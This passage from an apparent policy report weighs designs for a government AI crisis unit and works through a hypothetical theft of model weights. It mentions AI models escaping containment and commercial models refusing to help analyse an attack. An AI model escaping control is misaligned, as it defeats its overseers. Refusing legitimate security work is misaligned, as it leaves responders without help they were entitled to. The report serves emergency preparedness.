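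The unit would also need its own computers and models. In July, the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help analyse the attack, and an AI company could cut off a government customer during a dispute. American national security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. NSPM-11 calls for a plan for secure AI computing centres and a test range, if Congress provides the money. A crisis unit could use the range to run a copy of a suspect model safely.

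Access to companies is harder to arrange. NSPM-11 directs agencies to form partnerships through the National Security Agency (NSA) with "willing" companies, to share intelligence and rehearse attacks on AI systems. The NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. A company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and would be most tempted to do so when its own model had caused the emergency. A standing unit would be much stronger if the law gave it the right to see logs and send inspectors.

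Britain is closer to this design than the United States is, because the AI Security Institute already tests models and is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on incidents involving AI agents. To become a crisis unit, the institute would mainly need a duty rota, a place in COBR's situation cell and stronger access rights. Adding these would cost far less than creating a new organisation.

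In September, Trump suggested a more ambitious body, an "AI Force" that he compared to the Space Force. Graham (2026) reports in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* that he gave few details of its mission, authority or place in government. The Super Intelligence Force he announced in October is so far a policy task force.

### Objections to a new unit

People who train for an event that rarely comes tend to lose their skills or leave. An AI team would be especially vulnerable because its knowledge could be out of date within months. The usual answer is to have the unit test new models as they appear between crises, which would probably keep its staff sharp and make the jobs more attractive. But if the unit tested a model in March and called it safe, and the model escaped in May, the unit would have a stake in how the escape was explained. Someone from outside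 the unit should therefore lead the inquiry, as METR did at OpenAI.

A second worry is that a new unit could easily spend the first hours of an emergency arguing with existing bodies about who was in charge. Washington already has the NSA, CISA, the testing centre and the Super Intelligence Force, and Britain created both the AI Taskforce and the AI Cabinet committee this year. The risk would be smaller if the unit had no power to command anyone. In Britain it could report to COBR's response director like any other specialist team. In the United States it could supply the missing fourth line in a Unified Coordination Group, which would deal with the model itself. Agencies would still compete over budgets, but everyone would at least know whom the unit worked for during an emergency.

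The hardest problem is that many of the best experts come from the companies they would have to judge, and often hold shares in them. An engineer whose savings are in OpenAI stock should not be advising the president on whether to shut down an OpenAI model, but few people would sell their shares for two weeks of public service. American law partly solves this with the "special government employee", a temporary status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules, which the draft reserve page also mentions. That status drew heavy criticism when people in Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive held it. Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told the Sun that such arrangements have "been tried, and it has been difficult".

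According to the draft page, reservists would never advise on matters involving their own employers. That seems right, but in July the rule would have excluded everyone at OpenAI, and the government might have had to send engineers from Google or Anthropic to read a competitor's private logs. LawAI and its partners suggest barriers that keep people with conflicts of interest away from particular information or decisions, and waivers in some cases. Agencies would have to work these out in advance, since an ethics lawyer would struggle to do it during an emergency. Researchers from universities, nonprofits and government-funded centres such as RAND and MITRE usually have fewer conflicts. Many staff at the government-funded centres also hold clearances already, so a reserve could sensibly start there.

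Some people would object to preparing for AI separately. Emergency planners generally prefer an "all-hazards" system, which builds abilities that are useful in any crisis, because the next crisis is rarely the one they expected. A unit designed to handle escaped AI agents might be useless if the emergency was a flaw in encryption. There is a lot of truth in this objection, and the surge study also warns against preparing only for a fixed list of scenarios.

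The objection is weaker against a unit built around skills. People who can test a model's abilities would help if a model escaped, was stolen or was used to design a pathogen. All-hazards systems also make room for specialists. Britain's gets scientific advice from SAGE, so COBR's staff don't have to model epidemics themselves. But the encryption case shows a limit, because the government needed mathematicians, and a team of model testers would have had to bring them in.

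### The first 72 hours of a suspected theft

Model theft is a good test of the three designs because responding to it takes both ordinary detective work and AI expertise. In a hypothetical case, an American developer has an unreleased model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. At 3am an alarm shows that one of the developer's servers has been sending data abroad at 1 gigabit per second since midnight.

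Copying the model's 16 trillion bits over a connection that carries 1 billion bits a second takes about 4.4 hours. By 3am the thief has copied two thirds of the model and needs another 85 minutes. No government team could arrive in time, so the developer's own engineer cuts the connection. But the logs show similar traffic on two earlier nights, so a complete copy may already be abroad. The developer calls the government at 4am, which is hour 0 in the table.

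The table assumes that every design includes a good plan. The reservists already have clearances and computers, and start work at hour 24, after lawyers have checked them for conflicts of interest. The standing unit's duty officer joins the first call, and colleagues reach the developer's office by hour 8. All these times are rough judgements.

| Task | Skills needed | Plan only | With a reserve | With a standing unit |
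|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and lock the thief out | Network investigation | Hour 6 | Hour 6 | Hour 6 |
| Establish whether a complete, usable copy left | Network investigation, and knowledge of how developers store models | Hour 12, on the developer's word | Hour 36 | Hour 16 |
| Find where the files went and ask the hosts to freeze them | Detectives, intelligence analysts and diplomats | From hour 12 | From hour 12 | From hour 12 |
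| Judge what the thief could do with the model | Model testing, with cyber and biology specialists | Hour 24, on the developer's word | Hour 60 | Hour 36, or sooner if the unit has tested the model before |
| Warn the likeliest targets | Cyber defence and public health | Hour 30, in general terms | Hour 66, with specific advice | Hour 42, with specific advice |
| Check whether other developers have the same weakness | Protection of model weights | Partly, through CISA and the NSA | Hour 72 | Hour 72, but only at one or two companies |
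| Watch for the model in use or on sale | Intelligence, and engineers who can recognise a model from its answers | Partly | From hour 48 | From hour 24 |

Existing agencies can do the first and third tasks well. The FBI, for example, can trace a file transfer without an AI unit. For these tasks, the plan is mainly useful for putting the right people in contact.

A standing unit would give the committee an independent assessment of what the thief could do with the model about a day earlier than a reserve would. The right response depends on that assessment. If the model is very good at finding software flaws, CISA should warn banks and power companies at once. If it could help someone make a pathogen, health officials and the companies that sell synthetic DNA need to know first. If it is no more dangerous than models that anyone can already download, the FBI may prefer to keep quiet and follow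 the thief. The committee could choose among these responses by hour 24 with only the developer's word, but the developer has reasons to play down the danger.

That day matters less than it would with escaped agents, because a stolen file does not double every six hours. A thief also needs time and a lot of computing power to put the model to use. The reserve would therefore do fairly well here if its members already had their clearances. Clearing them would take several months, so if the government only started at hour 0, they would not be ready within the 72 hours.

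A small standing unit would struggle by the third night of an emergency. If a copy of an AI model were missing, for example, the unit's staff would have worked long shifts since the first day and might still have to find the copy and check a dozen other developers. Reservists briefed on the first day could take over the search, and those from universities and nonprofits could visit the other developers without exposing company secrets to a competitor's staff.
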